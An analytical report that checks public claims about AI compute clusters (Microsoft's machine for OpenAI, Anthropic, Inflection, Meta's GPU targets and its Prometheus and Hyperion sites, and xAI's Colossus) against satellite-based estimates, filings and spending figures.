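The cost is also uncertain. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the newsletter item *Horsepower for Next Gen Networks* reported only that an "undisclosed portion" of this paid for the machine. For a rough comparison, Pilz and colleagues put the cost of Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100s, at about $200 million in 2025 dollars, or $7,200 per GPU including the rest of the hardware. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have cost $72 million. Microsoft may well have paid more, because public laboratories often get larger discounts than companies.

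Microsoft followed the 2020 machine with a larger one in 2022, which trained GPT-4, and had deployed a still larger one by May 2024. In October 2026, 19,200 used A100s, the generation between the V100 and the H100, appeared on eBay. Because the listing mentioned a network card that Microsoft uses in its own cloud, Lockwood concluded that the chips came from one of Microsoft's supercomputers. He suggests it may have been the one in Iowa, where OpenAI probably trained GPT-4. If so, a machine with nearly twice as many GPUs as the 2020 one has already gone on sale as surplus.

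### Anthropic's investor deck

In early April 2023 TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's investor pitch deck. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a "frontier model" with the working name Claude-Next. The model was to be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) treated the $1 billion as the cost of developing this one model.

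Anthropic was vaguer about chips. The forum post *Anthropic is raising even more funds and the pitch deck seems scary* quotes a TechCrunch article, which reported that Claude-Next would need on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic implied that it "relies on clusters" with "tens of thousands of GPUs". The present tense leaves it unclear whether Anthropic already had such clusters or expected to have them by the time it trained the model. The published passages give no chip type, supplier or site. Anthropic also had a reason to stress scale, since it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

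The billion dollars is consistent with the tens of thousands of GPUs, since it would buy the hardware for about 24,000 H100s at the server price of October 2024. The training run needed far less money. At a utilisation of 40%, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s running at 16-bit speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. That is seven million GPU-hours, or $35 million even at $5 an hour. So most of the billion must have been for other things, such as experiments, salaries and serving users, unless Anthropic had a larger run in mind.

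By October 2024, when the 18 months ended, Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pilz and colleagues list both among the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They could not link either model to a particular supercomputer, so it remains unknown whether Anthropic trained them on a cluster of the size in the deck. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet had outgrown that size by the end of 2024, reaching about 209,000 H100-equivalents. The fundraising aim also proved modest, because Amazon alone had invested $8 billion before it added more in 2026, according to *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon*. Anthropic announced that the later investment came with a promise of nearly a gigawatt of capacity by the end of that year.

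### Musk's GPUs for Twitter

Also in April 2023, Business Insider reported, citing unnamed sources, that Elon Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter, which he had acquired the year before. A month earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI research. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk buys 10,000 GPUs for Twitter AI project*, it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter was the buyer, and the seller was not named. The chips would probably go to one of Twitter's two remaining data centres, in Atlanta or Oregon.

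The reported number of GPUs also changed as the story spread. Fox Business' headline, *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project*, could mean far fewer than 10,000. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Elon Musk buys tens of thousands of GPUs for Twitter AI project*, suggests at least 20,000, but the article itself gives approximately 10,000.

The reported price of "tens of millions of dollars" comes to less than $10,000 per GPU, which is low for new AI chips. The FPS Review's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for New Generative-AI Project at Twitter* valued an A100 at $10,000, so 10,000 of them would have cost $100 million before servers and networking. The same number of H100s would cost $250 million or more at 2026 retail prices. Musk may have had a large discount or bought older chips, or the sources may have known only about a first payment, but the reports don't show which.

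The reports also appeared too early to show whether the chips arrived. xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023, seems to have used other machines for its later models. Pilz and colleagues note that it trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud and Grok-3 on Colossus. The 10,000 GPUs may have run smaller jobs or served Twitter's users, but these sources don't link them to any model.

### Inflection's 22,000 H100s

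Inflection AI made the most specific of the three claims of 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded the start-up, which made a chatbot called Pi, in 2022. On 29 June 2023, Inflection AI (2023) announced that it had raised $1.3 billion and was building "the largest AI cluster in the world", with 22,000 H100s, with its partners Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave.

The cluster was much smaller at the time. Two days earlier it had "over 3,500" H100s, according to Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023). NVIDIA gave the exact number as 3,584, or 16% of the plan. Inflection's cluster was therefore "largest" only when its planned size was compared with what others already claimed to have, chiefly a 16,000-GPU cluster Meta had announced in May.

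Inflection AI also claimed 22 exaFLOPS for the cluster, or 22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, at 16 bits. This is the planned number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of one H100. The company said it had confirmed the cluster's performance in MLPerf, a standard speed test for AI hardware, but that test used only the 3,584 installed chips. Its estimate that the full cluster would rank second on the Top500 looks reasonable in hindsight, since Eagle came third that November with a third fewer H100s.

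Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* reported that Suleyman said most of the new money would go into the cluster. The 22,000 H100s would cost $660 million at $30,000 each, the price that the technology writer Siegler suggests. Servers and networking would bring the total to about $920 million at October 2024 prices, or 70% of the funding round, which is consistent with Suleyman's statement. But Inflection probably did not buy the chips outright, because CoreWeave operated the cluster and Inflection later asked CoreWeave for a refund. VentureBeat's *Inflection AI sets off fireworks with $1.3 billion funding* pointed out that Nvidia made the chips and was also the round's only new investor.

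On 22 November 2023, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) gave the next firm number, reporting that the company had trained its new model on 5,000 H100s, using about 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic had given the same amount of compute for Claude-Next seven months earlier, and Inflection's run showed that this did not require tens of thousands of GPUs.

Inflection added that it looked forward to training larger models on "the full capacity of our 22,000 GPU cluster". Some readers took this to mean that the cluster was complete, and Techzine reported that the company had 22,000 H100s at its disposal. The Decoder reported that the next model would be about ten times larger and appear in about six months. If that meant ten times the compute, 5,000 GPUs would have been too few to meet the schedule. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the training run would have taken almost ten months on 5,000 GPUs and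 a little over two months on 22,000.

Most of the team left before the six months were up. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Microsoft also agreed to pay about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's models, according to *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg's sources said Inflection was also trying to get rid of some of its computing capacity and wanted part of its money back from CoreWeave.

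Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal and collected internal documents from both companies. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) states that Microsoft "acquired compute clusters" along with the staff. The published version leaves out the details, as it does for the first cluster Inflection ordered. By August 2024, what remained of Inflection was short of chips and limited free use of Pi to "reduce the strain on its GPU resources".

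The most H100s Inflection is known to have used is 5,000, or 23% of the 22,000 it planned. The real peak was probably higher, because the company was also moving Pi onto H100s and had been expanding since June. But neither Inflection's posts nor the published CMA decision shows that it reached 22,000. Pilz and colleagues recorded several Inflection systems but could not confirm which one trained Inflection-2.5, the company's last model before the deal.

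Commentators still wrote as if the plan had been carried out. Understanding AI published *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* in the week of the Microsoft deal. Its subtitle said that 22,000 H100s had not been enough to save the company. That may be true, but it is weak evidence about scaling, because Inflection's largest documented training run used fewer than a quarter of that number.

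### How large 10,000 GPUs was, and is

Systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019, and Summit had the most of any leading machine. Microsoft's machine had 10,000 GPUs, 36% as many as Summit. Both used V100s, so Microsoft's also had roughly 36% of Summit's computing power. Comparisons with later clusters have to allow for faster chips, since the performance figures in Pilz and colleagues imply that a V100 has about an eighth of the 16-bit speed of an H100.

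| System | Date | GPUs | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | January 2019 | 27,648 V100s | about 3,500 |
| Microsoft's machine for OpenAI | May 2020 | 10,000 V100s | about 1,300 |
| Inflection's cluster, as tested | June 2023 | 3,584 H100s | 3,584 |
| Microsoft's Eagle, as tested | November 2023 | 14,400 H100s | 14,400 |
| xAI's Colossus | March 2025 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | about 200,000 |
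| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 400,000 Blackwells | about 1 million |

Inflection's partly built 2023 cluster was nearly three times as powerful as OpenAI's 10,000-GPU cluster of 2020. By March 2025, Pilz and colleagues were leaving out new machines below 2,000 H100-equivalents, so a new cluster the size of OpenAI's would have been too small to include.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 5% of the computing power Colossus had in March 2025 and 1% of what Abilene has now.

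## Meta: 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025

Meta is easier to track than Inflection because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has publicly set year-end targets for its chips, and the company reports its capital spending every quarter. But Meta appears never to have said whether it reached either of its two GPU targets, so the outcomes below are based mostly on outside estimates.

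| Date of claim | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | A research cluster of 16,000 A100s | Built |
| January 2024 | 350,000 H100s, and about 600,000 H100-equivalents in all, by the end of 2024 | No total from Meta; estimated 829,000 H100-equivalents owned and 562,000 running |
| January 2025 | More than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025 | No total from Meta; estimated 2.31 million H100-equivalents owned and 1.72 million running |
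| July 2025 | Prometheus, a one-gigawatt site, online in 2026 | 471 MW of IT power running on 31 August 2026 |
| July 2025 | Hyperion, 2 gigawatts by 2030 and 5 gigawatts later | Nothing running in late November 2026 |

### The target for 2024

Meta announced its Research SuperCluster in January 2022 and publicised it again in May 2023, shortly before Inflection claimed to be building a larger cluster. Meta's 16,000 A100s matched roughly 5,000 H100s, since an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. Meta (2024) wrote on its engineering blog that the cluster had helped it develop Llama and Llama 2, its first two generations of language models.

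In January 2024, Zuckerberg set Meta's next target at 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, 22 times as many GPUs as the previous target. Meta repeated the target on its engineering blog in March, describing the H100s as part of a portfolio with "compute power equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s". The other chips therefore had to supply the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, but Meta didn't say which chips they were or how it calculated the equivalence.

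Meta's wording fits a year-end total of 350,000 H100s better than a year's deliveries, though some readers took it to mean deliveries. In what it called a thought experiment, the trade publication The Next Platform added 350,000 to an outside estimate of the H100s Meta had received in 2023. The result was about 490,000, enough for twenty clusters of 24,576 and 140,000 more than the year-end reading gives.

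Meta certainly had the money to buy 350,000 H100s. At the October 2024 server price, they would have cost $11.8 billion, or $14.6 billion with the network. Meta's capital spending in 2024 was $39.2 billion, and it had bought some of the chips in 2023.

Epoch AI uses Meta's chip purchases to estimate that the company owned Nvidia chips equivalent to 603,000 H100s and AMD chips equivalent to another 220,000 at the end of 2024. Its median estimate for the combined total is 829,000, with a 90% interval from 658,000 to 1.05 million. By these estimates, Meta ended the year well above its target of 600,000 if that figure included AMD chips, and almost exactly on it if the figure covered only Nvidia's.

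Both readings count chips Meta owned. After allowing for installation time, Epoch AI estimates 562,000 H100-equivalents were running, with an interval from 368,000 to 778,000. Meta had probably bought what it promised, but the chance that all of it was working by 31 December is roughly even.

Meta's own reports don't settle the question, because neither the results that Meta (2025) published on 29 January nor the prepared remarks in its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) include a GPU count. Meta made clear in its usual warning about forward-looking statements that it didn't have to give one. But Zuckerberg's posts deserve more weight than most executives' posts, because Meta lists his Facebook and Threads accounts among the channels it uses to disclose important information to investors.

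### Two clusters of 24,576 GPUs

The largest clusters Meta described in March 2024 were far smaller than its fleet. It had built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which together made up 14% of the 350,000 H100s and 8% of the 600,000 H100-equivalents it was aiming for. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, both clusters together would draw about 71 megawatts of IT power. At August 2025 prices for large buyers, each would have cost roughly $770 million including network and storage, and Meta probably paid more in early 2024.

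The clusters differed mainly in their networks. One used Ethernet, the standard data-centre network, with an addition that lets servers read each other's memory directly. The other used InfiniBand, a specialised network sold by Nvidia. Meta wanted to learn which would scale better, and reported running large jobs on both without network bottlenecks. It was training Llama 3 on the Ethernet cluster at the time.

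Getting that performance took work after the chips were installed. In tests of how fast many GPUs could exchange data, small clusters immediately reached more than 90% of the possible bandwidth, while a large one reached anywhere from 10% to 90%. The large clusters also passed 90% after Meta improved data routing and changed its scheduling software to account for each server's position in the network. Meta also cut the time needed to start a job, which had sometimes been hours, to minutes.

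Meta's training runs were smaller still. According to Epoch AI, the largest Llama 3 model was trained on 16,000 H100s, about two-thirds of one cluster, and used roughly twice the training compute of GPT-4. Meta then built its cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, possibly by expanding or merging the earlier two. The 32,000-GPU run it disclosed in 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released.

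State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* shows that Meta has itemised little of its fleet. The index charts chip counts by owner, with data up to 1 October 2026, and gives no figure where the original source gave none. For Meta's own chips, it lists only the 16,000 A100s in the research cluster and the 49,152 H100s in the two 2024 clusters.

### What the other GPUs did

Most of the remaining GPUs ran or trained the recommendation systems that rank posts, videos and advertisements for each Facebook and Instagram user. In March 2024 Meta was running AI models hundreds of trillions of times a day. Epoch AI notes that Meta's recommendation models are large enough to need thousands of GPUs for training.

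Advertising shows why the work takes so much compute. When someone opens the app, one system narrows tens of millions of possible ads to a few thousand, and other systems choose from those. In the second half of 2024, Meta introduced Andromeda, a new version of the first system that it developed with Nvidia. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the company's January 2025 earnings call that Andromeda allowed models 10,000 times more complex and raised ad quality by 8% on the goals Meta had tested. Meta's ad revenue was $161 billion in 2024, so even small percentage gains can pay for many GPUs.

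Meta also began moving some of this work to MTIA, a chip it designed itself. In 2024 it used MTIA to run ranking models, and it planned to start training them on the chip in 2026. MTIA is not a GPU, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its totals because Meta used relatively few of the chips in 2025.

The split of GPUs between advertising and the AI lab is uncertain. Li said that most of Meta's 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but Epoch AI shows that advertising still might not get most of the new GPUs, because the core business's share could include spending unrelated to AI. For example, 70% of the spending might be on AI, and the core business might take 51% of the total. If that 51% included all of the 30% unrelated to AI, recommendation systems would get only 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending.

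Other evidence suggests a roughly even split. In a passing remark on a podcast in mid-2025, some analysts estimated that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Epoch AI's median estimate of the lab's share is 45% at the end of 2024 and 52% a year later, but it calls the later range, 33% to 81%, "vibe-sy". On these estimates, the lab had 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about four times as many at the end of 2025.

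### The target for 2025

On 24 January 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs. In his prepared remarks to investors five days later, he repeated the power target from the same post, "almost 1GW of capacity this year", but not the number of GPUs. Meta (2026) gave no count in its results for 2025 either.

The 1.3 million target counted GPUs of any age or speed, whereas the 600,000 figure for 2024 was in H100-equivalents. Comparing the target with outside estimates therefore requires a guess about the mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a fifth of them from AMD, and was running 1.72 million. For OpenAI's Nvidia chips at that date, Epoch AI assumes about three H100-generation chips for every two Blackwells, which averages 1.62 H100-equivalents per chip. With the same mix, Meta would have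 owned about 1.43 million GPUs and been running about 1.06 million.

Meta therefore probably reached 1.3 million GPUs if it counted all the chips it had received, but probably fell short if it counted only those in use. Neither conclusion is firm, because the interval for the owned fleet alone converts to between 1.16 and 1.76 million GPUs. Any A100s still in service would raise the count, and a larger share of Blackwells would lower it.

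Meta probably did bring online the "almost 1GW" it promised for 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that Meta's running fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100-equivalents that year. If every new chip had been a Blackwell, the new chips would have drawn about 0.96 gigawatts of IT power, and any older chips among them would have pushed the total above one gigawatt. The errors in both years' estimates leave room for doubt.

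These chips were spread over many sites. In October 2025 Prometheus, Meta's largest new AI site, had only 87,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Aiken* describes a smaller site in South Carolina, now with 147,000 H100-equivalents and 129 megawatts of IT power. Meta had also started renting capacity from cloud companies. Its reported 2025 deals included $14.2 billion with CoreWeave and $10 billion with Google, but little of that capacity, perhaps 91,000 H100-equivalents, was running by the end of the year. By October 2026 the State of AI Report listed $35.2 billion of Meta contracts with CoreWeave and up to $27 billion with Nebius.

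### Capital spending against guidance

Unlike its projected GPU counts, Meta's spending forecasts can be checked against published figures. The company gives a range for the year ahead with its annual results and narrows or raises it each quarter.

| Year | First forecast | Last forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30–37 billion | $38–40 billion | $39.2 billion |
| 2025 | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion | $72.2 billion |
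| 2026 | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $85.8 billion in nine months |

Meta's spending exceeded the top of its first forecast range by 6% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. It also slightly exceeded the last forecast for 2025, reported in KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

The range for 2026 has also risen. In April, Meta (2026) raised both ends by $10 billion, mainly because it expected to pay more for components and secondarily because of extra data-centre costs for later years, so the increase did not represent $10 billion more of chips. In July, Meta (2026) raised the lower end to $130 billion, and in October to $135 billion.

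Meta has to spend $49 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to reach $135 billion, the bottom of its range, and $59 billion to reach the top. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, put third-quarter spending at $34.9 billion, so the fourth quarter would have to be at least 41% higher. Spending grew by a similar proportion earlier in the year, rising 57% from $19.8 billion in the first quarter to $31.1 billion in the second. Meta also raised the bottom of the range with only ten weeks left in the year, so it presumably already knew of large deliveries or payments due by December.

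Paying for this has become harder. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment, fell from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026.

Capital spending is only a loose guide to the number of chips. It includes ordinary servers and buildings that will open years later, and leaves out most of what Meta pays for rented cloud capacity. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the gigawatt that Meta planned for 2025 would account for just over half of that year's capital spending. The announced cost of a single site can understate how much Meta spends on computers there. In 2024, Meta announced an investment of more than $800 million in its Aiken site. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $4.9 billion including computers, so Meta's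 figure probably left most of them out.

### Prometheus

In July 2025 Zuckerberg named two much larger sites. iAfrica reported that one of them, Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, would be a one-gigawatt "supercluster" and go online in 2026. ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* cited SemiAnalysis on Meta's plan to combine its own buildings with leased ones, which would let it grow faster.

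Satellite images show how far Meta took that idea. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the site combines conventional data centres, halls leased from the developers QTS and Vantage, and weatherproof tents, spread along the length of a business park. Epoch AI last updated the page on 2 October 2026, so the rows from November onwards are projections.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
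| 14 October 2025 | 76 MW | 87,000 |
| 18 January 2026 | 368 MW | 419,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | 471 MW | 536,000 |
| 30 November 2026 (projected) | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| 14 July 2027 (projected) | 868 MW | 989,000 |
| 1 July 2028 (projected) | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 |

The first Prometheus buildings came online before 2026, so Meta met the deadline for part of the site, but probably not for the full gigawatt. Even if Epoch AI's November projection were too low by its usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, the site would have about 950 megawatts of IT power.

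Zuckerberg may have meant facility power, which would be 810 to 950 megawatts in November 2026 at Epoch AI's default ratios. By that measure, Prometheus would pass one gigawatt between January and July 2027, at least a year before its IT power does.

The August figure rests on unusually direct evidence, infrared drone footage of six tents and the gas power plant next to them. Turbines with 69% of the plant's 200-megawatt capacity were running, and four of the six tents (67%) had warm roof vents. Because these shares nearly match, Epoch AI counted those four tents as operational and the other two as idle.

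Lack of electricity has delayed the site more than construction has. In May 2026 the six tents already looked structurally complete, but work on the power plant was continuing. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished by the end of August but had no power. Epoch AI expected six of them to start by the end of November, powered by a second gas plant, and the other six to start with a third plant due in the summer of 2028. If that schedule holds, the last six will be unused for almost two years. WOSU's *Meta secures supply of nuclear power to energize AI data centers* (2026) reported that Meta has also arranged nuclear power for Prometheus from TerraPower, Oklo and Vistra, but Epoch AI's dates for the tents all depend on gas.

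### Hyperion

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the larger and later of the two sites. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Meta was building a data centre of 2 gigawatts or more, large enough to cover a significant part of Manhattan. In July he named it Hyperion and said it would reach 2 gigawatts by 2030 and 5 gigawatts in the years after. ITPro reported a much faster start, with a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts expected in 2026.

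That first phase has not come online. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* listed no operational power on 27 November 2026. Meta began clearing the land in December 2024 and was laying foundations by October 2025. In September 2026, three of the nine main buildings were complete, with most of their cooling installed, and the ninth was only an outline on the ground.

Epoch AI projects 1,117 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 megawatts a year later. It takes both dates from the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, which expects two gas plants next to the campus to be ready by the end of 2028 and another nearby in 2029. Epoch AI expects all nine buildings to be running at the end of 2028, so the first ones could start earlier. If the utility keeps to its schedule, Meta will meet the target of 2 gigawatts by 2030, with little time to spare.

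At that size, Hyperion would hold 5.2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Meta owned in total at the end of 2025, and would have cost about $78 billion. Zuckerberg gave no year for the remaining 3 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's projection doesn't include them.

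## xAI's Colossus: 100,000 GPUs in 2024 and a claimed gigawatt in 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its first 100,000 GPUs online in about four months. Meta's Hyperion, by comparison, had no running computers almost two years after crews began clearing the land. xAI put its GPUs in an existing factory in Memphis, Tennessee, now known as Colossus 1, and ran many of them on gas generators until the grid could supply more power. It then took the same approach at a larger site nearby, now known as Colossus 2.

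Musk announced most of the milestones on X. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI. The S-1 that SpaceX filed that spring describes both sites and is a more reliable record to check Musk's posts against.

### The first 100,000 GPUs

In May 2024 Musk told investors that xAI would have 100,000 H100s running by autumn 2025. On 2 September 2024 he announced that they were online, about a year early. Fortune (2024) quoted his post: "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days."

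Counting back 122 days gives 3 May. Epoch AI dates the start of work on the building only nine days earlier, to 24 April, when a new road appeared in satellite images. SpaceX later repeated the 122-day figure in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked* reported that xAI set up the supercomputer in 19 days, but that can only cover the last part of the job.

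It is less clear whether the site had enough electricity on 2 September to run all 100,000 chips at once. In late July the grid supplied only 8 megawatts. According to Tom's Hardware, portable generators added 35 megawatts, for a total of 43. That was enough for about 32,000 H100s with some limits on their power. Epoch AI's estimate for 11 August is similar, at 25,000 chips and 35 megawatts of IT power.

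Over the summer the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), raised the grid supply to 50 megawatts. With July's generators, the site would have had 85 megawatts. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought 100,000 GPUs needed about 155 megawatts, and the utility put full capacity at 150 megawatts, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. At Patel's rate, 85 megawatts could run about 55,000 GPUs.

xAI would have needed another 70 megawatts within six weeks to run the rest of the chips, or 28 more generators of the same size. It may have obtained them, since it had about 240 megawatts of gas turbines at the site a year later. Epoch AI lists all 100,000 chips as running on 2 September, with 139 megawatts of IT power, but it gives no separate evidence for that entry, which has the same date as Musk's post. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, did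 not approve 150 megawatts for the site until that autumn.

Musk beat his autumn 2025 target even if many of the chips had to wait for that power. By February 2025, seven months early, the site had twice as many GPUs, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them.

### From 100,000 to 230,000 GPUs

Musk had also promised in September 2024 to double the site to 200,000 GPUs "in a few months". The expansion took five and a half months. Epoch AI counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) as online on 17 February 2025.

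xAI says one job ran on 150,000 GPUs, at least three-quarters of the site. Companies rarely state how much of a cluster a single job used. By comparison, Meta's largest disclosed training run used about a third of its 100,000-GPU cluster.

| Date | H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
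| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW |

The site reached its present size in July 2025, when xAI added 30,000 Blackwell GPUs. Two months later, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's usable capacity by about a quarter because xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers before the replacement cooling towers were ready. xAI still owned the same 230,000 chips, but the site could no longer cool them all at full power. Epoch AI restored the higher figure in November.

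Grid power lagged behind the chips. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported that another substation would open that autumn and bring the grid supply to 300 megawatts. Epoch AI saw a new substation complete and connected in February 2026. But in August 2026, the Memphis Commercial Appeal reported that MLGW supplied less than 160 megawatts to both Colossus sites together, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The computers at Colossus 1 alone need 340 megawatts at full load, so the site must have used other sources, such as its turbines, or run below its peak.

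### Colossus 2 before the gigawatt claim

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis on 7 March 2025, along with 100 acres next to it. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by 22 August. These could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. They noted that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to build as much, while xAI had taken six.

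The building had room for chips long before Memphis could power them, so xAI generated its own electricity in neighboring Mississippi. In mid-2025 it acquired a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, and the state soon allowed it to run gas turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. By September, seven 35-megawatt turbines were operating. Power lines connect the plant to Colossus 2, where xAI installed Tesla batteries to help manage the supply.

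Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to 19 October 2025, when the turbines looked connected and construction around them had mostly stopped. The cluster had 110,000 GB200s and 239 megawatts of IT power. At the end of December, Musk announced that xAI had bought a third building for the Colossus complex. *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth* (Abdullahi, 2025) described the purchase as a step towards two gigawatts across the Memphis sites.

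### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

On 17 January 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster. xAI planned to install 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at the site. Two days later, Epoch AI replied on X that Colossus 2 was running but would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. It had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run 550,000 Blackwells at full power even in winter. Epoch AI's post appears in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article.

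Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power that month even lower, at 239 megawatts, the same as in October. An image from 13 January showed one large array of cooling fans almost finished and two more under construction. Epoch AI counts the first array as operational only from April, which may explain why the site had more cooling than its working computers needed. By this estimate, a fifth of the planned 550,000 GPUs were running when Musk made the claim.

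In the table, facility power is 1.35 times IT power, the ratio that Epoch AI's estimates imply for October 2026. The last GPU count is Epoch AI's estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents divided by 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip.

| Date | GPUs at Colossus 2 | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | about 320 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | 110,000 | 239 MW | about 320 MW |
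| 6 April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | about 660 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | about 1,280 MW |
| 28 October 2026 | about 580,000 | 1,246 MW | about 1,680 MW |

The site's IT power reached a gigawatt about five months after Musk's post at the earliest. Epoch AI's June estimate is slightly below a gigawatt, but Epoch AI used the lowest figure SpaceX gave for the newest 220,000 GPUs, "over 400" megawatts. The previous GB300s drew 2,000 watts each, including their share of the server's power. At that rate the new ones would need 440 megawatts, bringing the site's IT power to 992 megawatts. Epoch AI's next estimate is for 28 October, so if it dated these chips too early, the delay could be as long as nine months.

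Counting facility power shortens the delay to between two and a half and five months, since the site passed a gigawatt by that measure between the April and June images. But the January claim is still false, because facility power was then only about a third of a gigawatt. Even with Colossus 1 included, the total in January was below a gigawatt, at 579 megawatts of IT power or about 780 megawatts of facility power.

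The claimed gigawatt matches the plan for the site, since the servers for 550,000 GPUs would draw about 1.09 gigawatts. The simplest explanation is that Musk described the planned cluster as if it were already running. By his later count, Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs in late September 2026, eight months after the post.

It is also uncertain whether Colossus 2 was the first site to reach a gigawatt. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to pass a gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, a month before Colossus 2. Cottier (2026) found in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus had each held the record.

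Epoch AI's forecasts for Colossus 2 have been both too early and too late. In November 2025 it forecast that the site would reach a gigawatt of facility power by February 2026, which was two to four months too early. In August 2026 it expected the third building to be complete in late February 2027, but it later counted that building as operational on 28 October 2026, four months sooner. Even with good images of the site, outside forecasters have trouble predicting when a company that builds this fast will finish.

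### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX's S-1 doesn't contain the January claim in the form Musk gave it. It breaks Colossus 2 into three stages, each with its own number of chips and megawatts of "compute power":

1. 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts, online in 91 days.
2. 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts, online in 64 days.
3. At least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts, which SpaceX still described as an expected expansion.

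Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which raises 210 megawatts to 239 in its estimates. The estimates are not fully independent of SpaceX because Epoch AI took the chip numbers from the filing. It then used images to judge when each stage was running and whether the cooling and turbines could support it. For the third stage, it found cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and generators for about 900.

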